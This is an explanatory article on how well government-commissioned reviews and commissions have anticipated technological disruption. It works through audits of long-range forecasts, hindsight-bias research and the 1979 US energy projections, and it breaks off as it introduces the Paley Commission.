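# The track record of commissioned strategic reviews in anticipating technological disruption

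## What commissioned reviews are and how to judge their foresight

A commissioned strategic review is a study of a broad policy question that a government or public body asks outsiders to carry out. British ministers have ordered reviews of pensions, climate change, university fees and airport capacity. The US Congress has created commissions on ballistic missiles, electronic commerce, emerging biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The reviewers gather evidence for months or years, then publish a report with recommendations, which the government is free to reject.

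Much of this work depends on guesses about technology, even when its subject is something else. Airport plans rely on assumptions about how people will want to travel in thirty years, and pension plans on assumptions about how long medicine will keep people alive. Technological disruption is a change in technology fast or large enough to overturn the assumptions behind current policy. A government with good warning of such a change can prepare for it, but bad advice may lead a government to spend a decade building for conditions that no longer exist. It is hard to establish how well reviews anticipate these changes, partly because the bodies called reviews differ so much in purpose.

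### The main forms

The most formal British version is the royal commission, a large panel that the monarch appoints by warrant at a minister's request. Royal commissions are now almost never used, and the last one, on reform of the House of Lords, finished in 2000. Ministers now prefer the independent review, led by one person or a small panel with a staff of civil servants. In a single-author review, one appointed person leads the work and signs the report. A well-known example is the Stern review of climate change, which Gordon Brown commissioned as chancellor in 2005.

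Nobody knows how many commissioned reviews there have been, and the UK government holds no systematic data on them. In *Reviewing reviews*, a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Paxton and Rutter (2025) collected 66 independent reviews that ministers commissioned between May 2010 and July 2024, or just under five a year. The true number is higher, because they searched the titles of House of Commons debates for four keywords and missed some prominent reviews, including Lord Hutton's on public service pensions.

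In the United States, a blue-ribbon commission is a temporary panel of prominent people whom a president or Congress appoints to study a question and recommend action. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary body that Congress establishes, that has an advisory or commemorative role, that includes at least some members chosen by members of Congress, and that reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and the end of 2025. The count excludes commissions that a president set up alone, and it includes the Route 66 Centennial Commission, which was not expected to make forecasts. The Service says it may have missed some commissions because Congress often creates them within much longer laws.

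The table puts the British types that Paxton and Rutter distinguish beside the American one.

| Form | Who creates it | Who does the work | Usual subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission (UK) | The monarch, at a minister's request | A chair and panel, typically 10 to 16 people | Large or contentious policy areas |
| Independent review (UK) | A minister | One reviewer or a panel from outside government | Any policy area |
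| Internal review (UK) | A minister | Varies; government runs it and often keeps the findings private | Any policy area |
| Public inquiry (UK) | A minister, with or without statutory powers | A chair, sometimes with panellists | Particular events that cause public concern |
| Congressional commission (US) | Congress, usually by statute | Members whom congressional leaders choose, wholly or in part | A policy problem, an event or an anniversary |

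Unlike other commissioned reviews, a public inquiry is an official investigation of a particular event or failure. Its first job is to establish what went wrong, so scoring it for foresight makes little sense, though inquiries often judge other people's foresight. Some inquiries overlap with other kinds of review. The 9/11 Commission investigated a single day's attacks and then proposed a new structure for American intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service classifies it as a policy commission.

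Unlike all of these, standing expert panels do not dissolve. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has issued repeated assessments since 1990, so its scientists can correct earlier projections. A temporary review has usually disbanded years before anyone can check its members' forecasts. Temporary bodies are also easier to steer. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025), in *Bespoke science*, studied the scientific committees that governments improvised during the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that a government controls such a committee either by choosing members who share its preferences or by giving it a narrow mandate that keeps unwelcome advice out of scope. Their case studies, from six countries, illustrate the theory more than they test it. Narrow mandates matter a good deal for foresight because a panel can miss a large change outside its mandate even if none of its members makes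 a mistake.

### Why governments appoint reviews

Paxton and Rutter list eight reasons for commissioning a review, and forecasting is not one of them. The closest is wanting to understand a problem before making policy on it, as with Dame Carol Black's 2020 review of the British drugs market. Most of the others have little to do with the future. Some subjects still require a review to look ahead. The three outsiders the Labour government appointed in 2024 to review defence, for example, had to consider how threats to the country were changing.

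Ministers often commission a review when they have already decided what to do. In 2002 Brown wanted to raise National Insurance, a tax on earnings, to pay for more spending on the health service, and the Wanless review gave him the basis for doing so. He had passed over another candidate to lead it, Adair Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions about the service. Other reviews are meant to build consent for something painful, as royal commissions once were. The Stern review was aimed mainly at a foreign audience, because Brown hoped it would give Britain influence before international climate talks.

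Another motive for commissioning a review is delay. Gordon Brown agreed to the Pensions Commission of the mid-2000s only on a timetable that put its final report after the 2005 election, when he might be able to bury it. The report instead led to major reform, much of it while he was prime minister. The Browne review of tuition fees and the Airports Commission were also each due to report just after a general election. American critics similarly complain that commissions let members of Congress take credit for addressing a subject without taking a position on it. Herbert Hoover admitted in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions mainly to keep troublesome people busy (Tama, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, 2011).

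Statistical evidence supports some of this. Cisternas (2026), in *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, used Chilean records from 1990 to 2022 and a very large news database to estimate what made a government more or less likely to appoint an expert commission. Chilean governments used commissions more when disapproval of the president was high and when critical events were frequent. They used them less when the events were severe or prolonged, which Cisternas reads as a sign that handing authority to experts had by then become riskier than keeping it. An earlier British study, *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), compared issues that led to an inquiry with a random draw from 620 that did not. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the choice. Neither result transfers easily to a review of, say, broadband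 policy, because both studies concern governments under pressure from recent events and the British one excluded commissions that give policy advice.

The motive for commissioning a review shapes what it can be expected to foresee, because it influences the terms of reference, which set out what the reviewers must examine and what they must leave out. If a minister wants support for a tax rise and the reviewers provide it, we learn very little about their foresight from their silence about some coming technology. Reviewers do have some say over their terms, however. The Pensions Commission was first asked to examine the closure of private-sector pension schemes. Its members concluded that the bigger problem was how few private employees had any employer-supported pension, so they went back to the government and got a wider scope. A narrow brief therefore excuses many omissions, but not those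 of reviewers who saw that the question was wrong and answered it anyway.

### Foresight, influence and good advice

People who call a review a success or a failure tend to conflate three questions: whether the reviewers foresaw the change, whether the government followed their advice, and whether the advice was right.

A commission's forecast can be accurate and still have little influence at first, as the US Commission on National Security/21st Century shows. In January 2001 the commission, co-chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on Americans on American soil was likely within the next 25 years. By Tama's account, the press barely reported the warning and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. Eight months later terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center. Journalists then rediscovered the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman drafted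 a bill based on its main proposal. The Department of Homeland Security was established in November 2002, with some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees.

The commission showed good foresight, though 25 years is a generous span. It had no influence in August 2001 but a great deal by the end of 2002. Whether its recommendation was sound remains an open question, because a correct warning of an attack does not prove that merging 22 organisations was the best way to prevent another. A review can also have influence without foresight. A minister who appoints a review to support a settled policy will probably adopt its recommendations, whatever its members failed to see.

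Judging a review's foresight takes more than calling it a success or a failure. Suppose that in 2000 a ministry asks a panel what will change in public libraries by 2015, and the panel names ten changes. Four of them happen, including self-service checkout, and these are hits. The other six, such as machines that print any book at the desk, do not happen, and these are false alarms. Two changes that nobody on the panel mentioned, including the lending of electronic books, also happen, and these are misses.

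The panel therefore foresaw four of the six changes that occurred (67%), but only four of its ten warnings (40%) proved correct. Both figures matter because a panel can raise the first to 100% by predicting every imaginable change, which would sharply lower the second. The scores also depend on the success window, the span of years around a forecast date within which the event counts as correctly predicted. If self-service checkout had arrived in 2017, a marker who allowed three years' grace would have recorded a hit, while a stricter marker would have recorded a false alarm. A warning can also be scored as a false alarm because the government acted on it and prevented the danger.

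### A four-step test, and what it guards against

Judging a real review takes more than lining up its report against later events. A fair test has four steps.

1. Establish what the government asked. The terms of reference show whether the technology was within the reviewers' remit at all, and whether they tried to widen it.
2. Establish what the reviewers said, in their own words and with any dates or probabilities they gave. A forecast can be a hit or a false alarm. A scenario, which is a possible future that its writers work out without claiming it to be the most likely one, cannot be scored in the same way.
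3. Find out what informed people outside the review were saying at the time. Reviewers who missed something that specialists were already discussing did worse than reviewers who missed what everybody missed.
4. Compare all this with what happened.

People skip the third step, which can lower a review's standing as well as raise it. The Congressional Research Service's list includes the National Commission on Terrorism, which Congress created in 1998, and this makes Hart and Rudman's warning look less isolated.

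That step also offers some protection against hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. In one, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group of 20 was not told the ending and gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%. Another 20 read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won. They were asked to judge the chances from the same facts, but put a British victory at 57.2%.

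Reading a false ending also made it seem likelier. Students told that the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, against 21.3% among those given no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the reported outcome seemed likelier to those who had read it. On average, the report roughly doubled the odds that students gave the outcome. It also changed which facts seemed important. In another run of the experiment, students who believed that the British had won rated the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, against 4.28 among those given no ending.

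Hindsight bias also affects how people read old reports. A reader who knows which technology succeeded will notice the paragraph that mentions it and pass over the pages that pointed elsewhere. Trying to ignore the outcome does not help much. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might, which is the reason to read what other people wrote at the time.

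Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. This weakens confidence in the 1975 numbers more than in the bias itself, which researchers have found in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and patent disputes.

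A second distortion comes from the choice of cases. People remember the prominent commission that failed to see what was coming and forget the dull but accurate report that a ministry quietly used. Working from a list of commissions instead of from memory can give a different result. Tama looked at more than 50 American national security commissions, which have a reputation for uselessness, and found that a surprisingly large number had prompted or influenced important reforms. This finding concerns influence, not foresight, and "surprisingly large" is not a rate, but it shows that people overlook commissions that had an effect.

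Case studies can therefore explain how a particular panel came to see or miss a change, but not how often panels do so. Estimating that share requires listing reviews without regard to how they turned out, then scoring all of them or a random sample. Even the best lists are not fully representative. Paxton and Rutter's 66 are reviews that the House of Commons thought worth a debate, so reviews that drew little attention are the most likely to be missing.

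## Dated predictions checked against events

The simplest test of foresight is to check dated predictions once their dates have passed, but few people do this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported that he had not come across any high-profile long-range study whose authors or funders had gone back to check it. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-making organisation he worked for, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so it paid a consultancy, Bryce Space and Technology, to score a large set of them.

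### How the Bryce study worked

Muehlhauser chose 17 documents that made forecasts at least ten years ahead. He preferred authors who had put real effort into the work, had said which outcomes were more likely, and were writing for a demanding audience such as a national government, so the sample leans towards careful forecasting. The Bryce team dropped the sample's most typical blue-ribbon commission report, the Brundtland Commission's *Our Common Future* (1987), a United Nations report on environment and development, because it cited other people's forecasts instead of making its own.

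*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports that the team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and set aside eight as too vague or too conditional to assess. The team looked for evidence of what had happened, normally from at least two independent sources, and reached a verdict on 435 forecasts. It did not score the rest, more than two-fifths of the total, because time or information ran out.

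To score the predictions, the team assigned fixed meanings to vague words. It read "several" as four to ten, "significant" growth as more than 15%, and "soon" as within five years. It treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would happen. It excluded sentences with "may", "could" or "perhaps" because it did not consider them forecasts. These rules matter for official reports, which contain a great deal of hedging, because a report that used "could" throughout would have no predictions to score.

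A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1980 about 2000, the event had to occur within six years of 2000, between 1994 and 2006. *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, which US government agencies prepared for the White House and published in 1980, predicted that North America, Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand would have a combined population of 809 million in 2000. They reached that total in 1995, so the forecast succeeded. The forecast for Africa's death rate also succeeded, because the rate fell to the predicted 11.3 per thousand in 2005. Latin America's birth rate fell to the predicted level in 1990, four years before the window opened, so that forecast failed. The forecast that Mexico would have 131 million people in 2000 also failed. The actual population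 was about 30 million lower, and it had still not reached 131 million in 2018.

### What the scores were

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The table gives the results by document and marks the documents that a public body ordered or produced. The rates are calculated from the counts of successes because two of the percentages Mullins prints do not match those counts.

| Document | Public body behind it | Main method | Successes | Rate |
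|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle, *Agriculture 2000* (1983) | None (farm-credit associations paid) | Several | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| *Outlook for Space* (1975) | NASA | Quantitative trends | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | None | Models | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974) | None | Models | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| *Growth of the World's Urban and Rural Population* (1969) | United Nations | Quantitative trends | 17 of 40 | 43% |
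| *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976) | NASA | Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| *Overall Socio-economic Perspective of the World Economy* (1990) | United Nations | Models | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967) | None | Scenarios | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980) | US presidency | Models | 18 of 49 | 37% |
| *Energy: Global Prospects* (1977) | None | Scenarios | 5 of 15 | 33% |
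| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, first assessment (1990) | United Nations agencies | Source analysis, scenarios | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Leontief and others, *The Future of the World Economy* (1977) | United Nations | Models | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| *Facing the Future* (1979) | OECD | Scenarios | 19 of 76 | 25% |
| *Agriculture: Toward 2000* (1979) | UN Food and Agriculture Organization | Quantitative trends | 2 of 10 | 20% |
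| RAND, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) | None | Expert sourcing | 11 of 61 | 18% |
| *Global Trends 2015* (2000) | US National Intelligence Council | Expert sourcing | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The rows add up to 431 forecasts, four fewer than the stated total, and Mullins's breakdown by subject gives 147 successes instead of 152. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall result.

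Documents sponsored by a public body scored 113 of 310 (36%) and the others scored 39 of 121 (32%), so official sponsorship made no visible difference. Most of the official documents were not commissioned reviews in the strict sense, because the agency's own staff wrote them. Three came closer. The Global 2000 team drew on outside experts as well as federal agencies, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich industrial countries) set up a project group to write *Facing the Future*, and the United Nations turned to the economist Wassily Leontief. Together these three scored 41 of 141, or 29%.

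Success rates estimated from a single document are very imprecise. If the 49 Global 2000 forecasts were independent, the standard error of their success rate would be the square root of 0.367 × 0.633 / 49, or 0.069, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 50% around the observed 36.7%. The same calculation for *Facing the Future* gives 15% to 35%. The two intervals overlap, and a gap this wide between the two rates would occur by chance about one time in six.

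Even that interval is too narrow, because the forecasts were not independent. Global 2000 predicted birth rates in 2000 for both Latin America and the rich countries as a group, and both rates reached the predicted level in 1990, ten years early. One mistaken view of how fast fertility was falling probably caused both errors, and the 49 forecasts include other groups of related predictions on death rates, farmland and fertiliser. Many of the scored forecasts concern population and natural resources, so they provide little evidence about technology.

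Technology forecasts succeeded about as often as the rest, at 47 of 128 (37%). Economic forecasts succeeded least often, at 17 of 91 (19%), and this was the only difference between subjects that Mullins found statistically significant.

### Whether the method mattered

Mullins also sorted the forecasts by method. Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a measured series forward, succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80). The success rate was 41% for qualitative trend analysis, which continues a trend by judgement, 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios, and 16% (10 of 61) for expert sourcing, which means asking specialists what they expect. Fisher's exact test, which measures how easily chance could produce such a gap, gave a probability of 0.0001 for quantitative trends against expert sourcing and 0.009 against scenarios. The probability against computer models was 0.10, which is weak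 evidence of any difference.

All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, RAND's 1964 study, so nobody can tell whether expert sourcing did badly or only that document did. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that governments should extrapolate more and consult less. The study was unusual, an early and very ambitious use of the Delphi method, in which specialists answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. RAND, a research institute that grew up serving the US Air Force, had developed the method. The study's participants looked up to 50 years ahead, and several of their predictions were so loosely worded that the scorers struggled to assess them. One was that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", a description the bazooka had fitted since 1942.

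The advantage of quantitative trends is nearly as fragile, because half of the method's 38 successes come from NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Without that document the method scores 19 of 52, or 37%, which is level with models. The NASA forecasts also involved expert judgement, since each was made by one person active in the technology concerned. Separating the effect of method from the effects of author and subject would require putting the same questions to forecasters who use different methods, as later experiments on expert groups did.

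### How much the 35% means

A success rate means little unless we know how often random guesses would succeed. To estimate this, Mullins's team assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest error they kept (23 years). A 20-year forecast has a 13-year window, counting the target year, so a random date has a 13 in 59 (22%) chance of success. The average over all forecast lengths from one to 36 years is 21%.

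Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the test showed only that no method did significantly worse than the 21% success rate expected from guessing. Trends, models and scenarios did beat guessing. Expert sourcing succeeded in 10 of the 58 forecasts that entered the test, or 17%, which was below the guessing rate, though not significantly.

A random guess is also more likely to succeed on a longer forecast, because the window for success widens. By the team's own figures, it succeeds 12% of the time on a ten-year forecast and 35% of the time on a 33-year one. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 therefore barely beat chance, with a score of 38%, while Global 2000 scored 37% on 20-year forecasts, clearly better than the 22% expected by chance. The widening window also weakens one of Mullins's more surprising results, that forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded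 about as often (36%) as ten-year ones (34%). A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still succeed, compared with three years for a ten-year forecast.

Muehlhauser does not find the random baseline convincing, and by the time the study was finished he had doubts about much else in it. His main doubt, explained in notes that Open Philanthropy published with his essay, is that Bryce's team treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first occur in about a given year. Many forecasts are not claims of that kind. In 1975 a forecaster wrote that in 1985 the American deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna. The team marked this wrong by 13 years, because it had already been true in 1972. Another forecaster predicted that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That was correct, but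 it has no date of first occurrence, so it makes no sense to judge it by a window of years around 2000.

The spreadsheets attached to the study contain errors of this sort in both directions. The climate panel's 1990 assessment forecast a carbon dioxide level of 375 to 400 parts per million in 2010. The actual level was 389, but the team scored the forecast as a failure because the concentration had first reached 375 in 2003, a year before the window opened. The Global 2000 forecast of fertiliser use in Latin America was about 30% too high for 2000, but the team scored it as a success because consumption passed the predicted level around 2003.

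Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and he is right about the finer comparisons, but the overall rate is useful as a rough order of magnitude. A fairer rule for judging the predictions would change many individual verdicts, and nobody can say in advance whether the total would rise or fall. Projections that give a number for a stated year, such as those energy agencies publish, avoid much of this trouble because a reader can compare the forecast with the actual figure.

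Some of the difficulty comes from the original documents, and no scoring rule can fix it. RAND's panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. It also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, that came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Few forecasters said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed even odds and a bad one for someone who claimed near certainty.

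### The same team's study of technology forecasts

The Bryce study grew out of earlier work for the Pentagon, in which the same consultancy, then called the Tauri Group, scored 300 technology forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, method and time horizon, were associated with accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts drawn from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

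They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods best at predicting when. The second study did not support this division of labour, which would suit a commission whose members could list the coming changes and leave the dates to statisticians. Among its long-range forecasts, about two-thirds of the events predicted from quantitative trends had occurred by the time of scoring, whether or not in the predicted year, compared with about a third of those predicted by experts. Almost all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 panel, so this result does not refute the earlier finding, but it leaves that finding without support over long periods.

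In the earlier work, forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Fye and colleagues could find nothing in their data to explain the difference.

### Older audits

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change.

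Wise's most important finding for commissioned reviews is that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than they predicted the technology itself. A minister usually needs to know about the effects, such as what a machine will do to jobs, schools or the army. If Wise's result holds more widely, a panel could get its technical chapters right and still give poor advice.

The best-known audit of a single document concerns Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, a private research organisation. The book was commissioned, though not by a government. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society, set up a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000, which asked Kahn, one of its members, to compile a baseline of likely developments. The resulting work included a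 list of one hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds rate every item on the list from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or better. The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and a cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

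Albright then sorted the list into nine fields. Forecasts in computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were 50% correct or less. Albright asked whether Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, had made computers and communication more predictable. This is plausible, because the law gave forecasters a steady, measured trend to follow and the other fields had nothing as regular. It would also fit what Fye and colleagues found about computers. But neither audit tests the idea, and one of nine fields was likely to stand out anyway.

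The 45% pass rate looks worse given how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), assessing the audit in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they could have meant something weaker. He points to a second list of 25 developments that they call less likely and rate as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities from one in six to five in six. They must therefore have rated the hundred "very likely" items above five in six, or 83%. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to their broad scenarios and not to the list, which seems fair because they called the hundred items on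 it very likely.

Albright's marks have their own weakness, because the judges knew how the century had turned out. They agreed on plain items such as satellite broadcasting but disagreed on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Hindsight bias can affect vague items most, because a judge has to decide what the forecast meant. The Bryce team's result offers some reassurance, since they arrived at 38% using 32 forecasts from the same book and a quite different rule.

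### Two official reports

The Bryce set doesn't include the two most famous early American reports on coming technology, because Muehlhauser wanted documents written after about 1965, when forecasters had a decent amount of modern science to draw on. Both reports still show problems that anyone scoring a commission's predictions has to face.

*Technological Trends and National Policy* came out in the summer of 1937. A subcommittee of the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, wrote it under the direction of University of Chicago sociologist William Ogburn. The subcommittee singled out thirteen inventions that it expected to have large social effects, including television, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber, the mechanical cotton picker, prefabricated houses and "tray agriculture", the growing of crops in trays of nutrient solution. Several were excellent choices,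 particularly the cotton picker, which transformed farm work in the American South. Tray agriculture did not become an important source of food.

Critics usually fault Ogburn's committee for leaving out nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and the jet engine, all of which mattered within about ten years. The complaint is fairer for some of these than for others. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission in 1937; Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did so at the end of 1938. Several countries were developing radar in secret. Frank Whittle had run a jet engine on a test bench in England only that April. Penicillin was the easiest of the four to find out about, since Alexander Fleming had published on it in 1929, but no one had yet made it into a usable drug. A well-read committee could perhaps have named one or two of these as possibilities, but hardly anyone knew enough to name all four.

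*Toward New Horizons* (1945) had a narrower brief and a well-funded client, the US Army Air Forces. A committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán surveyed the technical advances of the war, considered their implications and recommended research. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* treats the report as arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The committee expected supersonic aircraft, pilotless aircraft and homing missiles, all of which were later developed. The air force had not asked about civilian life, so leaving it out does not count as a miss.

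Correct predictions are hard to score because a review can help bring about what it predicts. Von Kármán's committee advised the organisation that would fund supersonic and missile research to do so, and the forecast was therefore partly responsible for the machines that later appeared. The National Academies' chapter avoids this problem by treating accuracy as inessential and judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That standard is sensible for an air force, but it does not measure foresight.

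### Changes that nobody forecast

Every success rate in these audits, including the library panel's four correct warnings out of ten, is the share of forecasts that proved correct, so it doesn't count events missing from the forecasts. A report with five safe, correct predictions would score 100% even if it left out the main event of the period.

Several documents in the Bryce study included forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for years when neither country still existed. Mullins treats this as a problem of interpretation, because the scorers had to decide which territory each forecast now referred to, and holds that the forecasters could not have anticipated the change. That may be true, but the collapse of the Soviet Union did more to upset projections of the world in 2000 than most of the things the forecasters did predict. The study did not count the failure to predict it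 as a separate error.

Part of this comes from the format. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that most forecasters work over a short, fixed period and cannot take in signals that appear after they finish, so their forecasts are useful only briefly. The council proposed a permanent forecasting system.

Counting misses requires listing the changes that mattered and then searching the old reports for each one. The complaints against the 1937 committee are a crude version of this, and they depend heavily on who writes the list and when. A critic in 1960 might well have put nuclear energy first, while many people today would start with the electronic computer.

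## Energy reviews: projected figures against actual figures

Energy forecasts leave less room for argument over which changes mattered, because they usually give a quantity for a specific year, such as the coal a country will burn in 2000, and a statistical agency later measures the actual amount.

The usual measure of a miss is the relative error:

relative error = (forecast − actual) / actual

The result is positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low. Dividing by the actual figure makes errors in barrels of oil comparable with errors in tonnes of coal.

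In 1979 a team at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, forecast that Americans would use 114 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy in 2000, up from about 74 in 1976. Actual use in 2000 was 99 quads, so the forecast was 15% too high.

The team's 15% error was much smaller than the error of two simpler forecasts. Assuming in 1976 that energy use would never change would have given a total 25% too low, and continuing the 4.4% annual growth of 1963 to 1971 would have given about 208 quads, which was 110% too high. But a country's energy use changes slowly, so a forecaster gets most of the total right just by knowing where it starts. The team forecast 40 quads of growth and only 25 came, so its growth forecast was 60% too high.

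### Two American studies of 1979

Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, checked that forecast, which Sam Schurr's team at Resources for the Future made, and another from the same year. The second came from a panel of economists, chaired by Hans Landsberg, whom the private Ford Foundation paid to advise on the next twenty years. No public body ordered either study, so they are not commissioned reviews in the strict sense, but like such reviews they gave a government in the middle of an oil crisis advice that depended on long-range forecasts.

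Both reviews were more cautious than the industry. In 1978 electricity companies still expected demand to grow by more than 5% a year for a decade, as Michael Coda recalled in *Resources*, but by 1983 demand was 2% lower than in early 1979. Landsberg's group forecast about 120 quads for 2000, which was 21% too high. Schurr's team also broke its total down by sector, which shows where its 15% error came from. The errors below are calculated from Joskow's figures.

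| Sector | Forecast for 2000 (quads) | Actual (quads) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 22.0 | 20.5 | +7% |
| Commerce | 21.8 | 17.2 | +27% |
| Industry | 47.4 | 32.6 | +45% |
| Transport | 15.6 | 26.7 | −42% |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 | +250% |
| Total | 114 | 99 | +15% |

The forecast of total energy use was much more accurate than the sector forecasts because the shortfall in transport cancelled most of the excess in industry. The sector errors, regardless of direction, add up to 37 quads, or 37% of actual use. Part of the transport gap comes from a difference in accounting, since Schurr's team put 1976 transport use at 15.6 quads and later government statistics put it at 19. Joskow calls the industrial forecast about 30% too high, which is the gap as a share of the forecast. As a share of actual industrial use, the gap is 45%.

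The largest error in the projection for industry came from assumptions about the makeup of the economy. Schurr's team assumed that manufacturing would grow 20% faster than the economy as a whole, but its share of GDP fell from 22.5% in 1978 to 15.8% in 2000, and the industries that use the most energy came to make up a smaller share of manufacturing.

Much of the error in transport came from policy and how drivers responded to it. The team expected every car on the road to meet the federal standard of 27.5 miles per gallon by 2000, and total mileage to rise by 38%. Cars actually averaged 22.0 miles per gallon, and mileage rose by about 150%. Many buyers also switched to sport utility vehicles, which only had to meet a looser standard for light trucks. The team had noticed this loophole and the possibility that truck-like vehicles would become popular, but left the shift out of its projections.

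Both groups' clearest technological miss was in electricity. They expected coal and nuclear power to supply most of the new generation. Schurr's team seems to have accepted an official range of 256 to 396 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and the actual figure was less than half the bottom of that range. Neither group saw a future for natural gas in power stations. The combined-cycle gas turbine, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, appears in Schurr's book but plays no significant part in the forecast. In the five years before Joskow wrote, American companies completed about 150 gigawatts of new capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired.

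The price forecasts were also wrong. Landsberg's demand forecast assumed that energy would cost nearly 50% more in 2000 after inflation, but Joskow found that real prices were about the same as in 1979. Because people use more energy when it is cheaper, the forecasters would presumably have predicted even higher consumption if they had known the true prices, and missed by more than 15% or 21%.

Joskow nevertheless concludes that both studies have held up quite well, largely because of their advice that the government should end price controls on oil and gas, put a price on pollution and avoid huge demonstration projects. Federal policy later moved most of the way towards these recommendations. Joskow does not show that the studies caused this, and he wrote the paper for a collection honouring Schurr and Landsberg, so it was unlikely to be harsh. He also observes that ending price controls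 helped to make gas plentiful and gas-fired power stations attractive. Neither group foresaw this effect, which was one of the policy's largest.

### The Paley Commission

In January 1951, as the Korean War pushed up the price of raw materials, President Truman appointed the President's Materials Policy Commission under William Paley, the head of the broadcaster CBS. Its report, *Resources for Freedom*, came out in June 1952 and projected US demand for materials to 1975.

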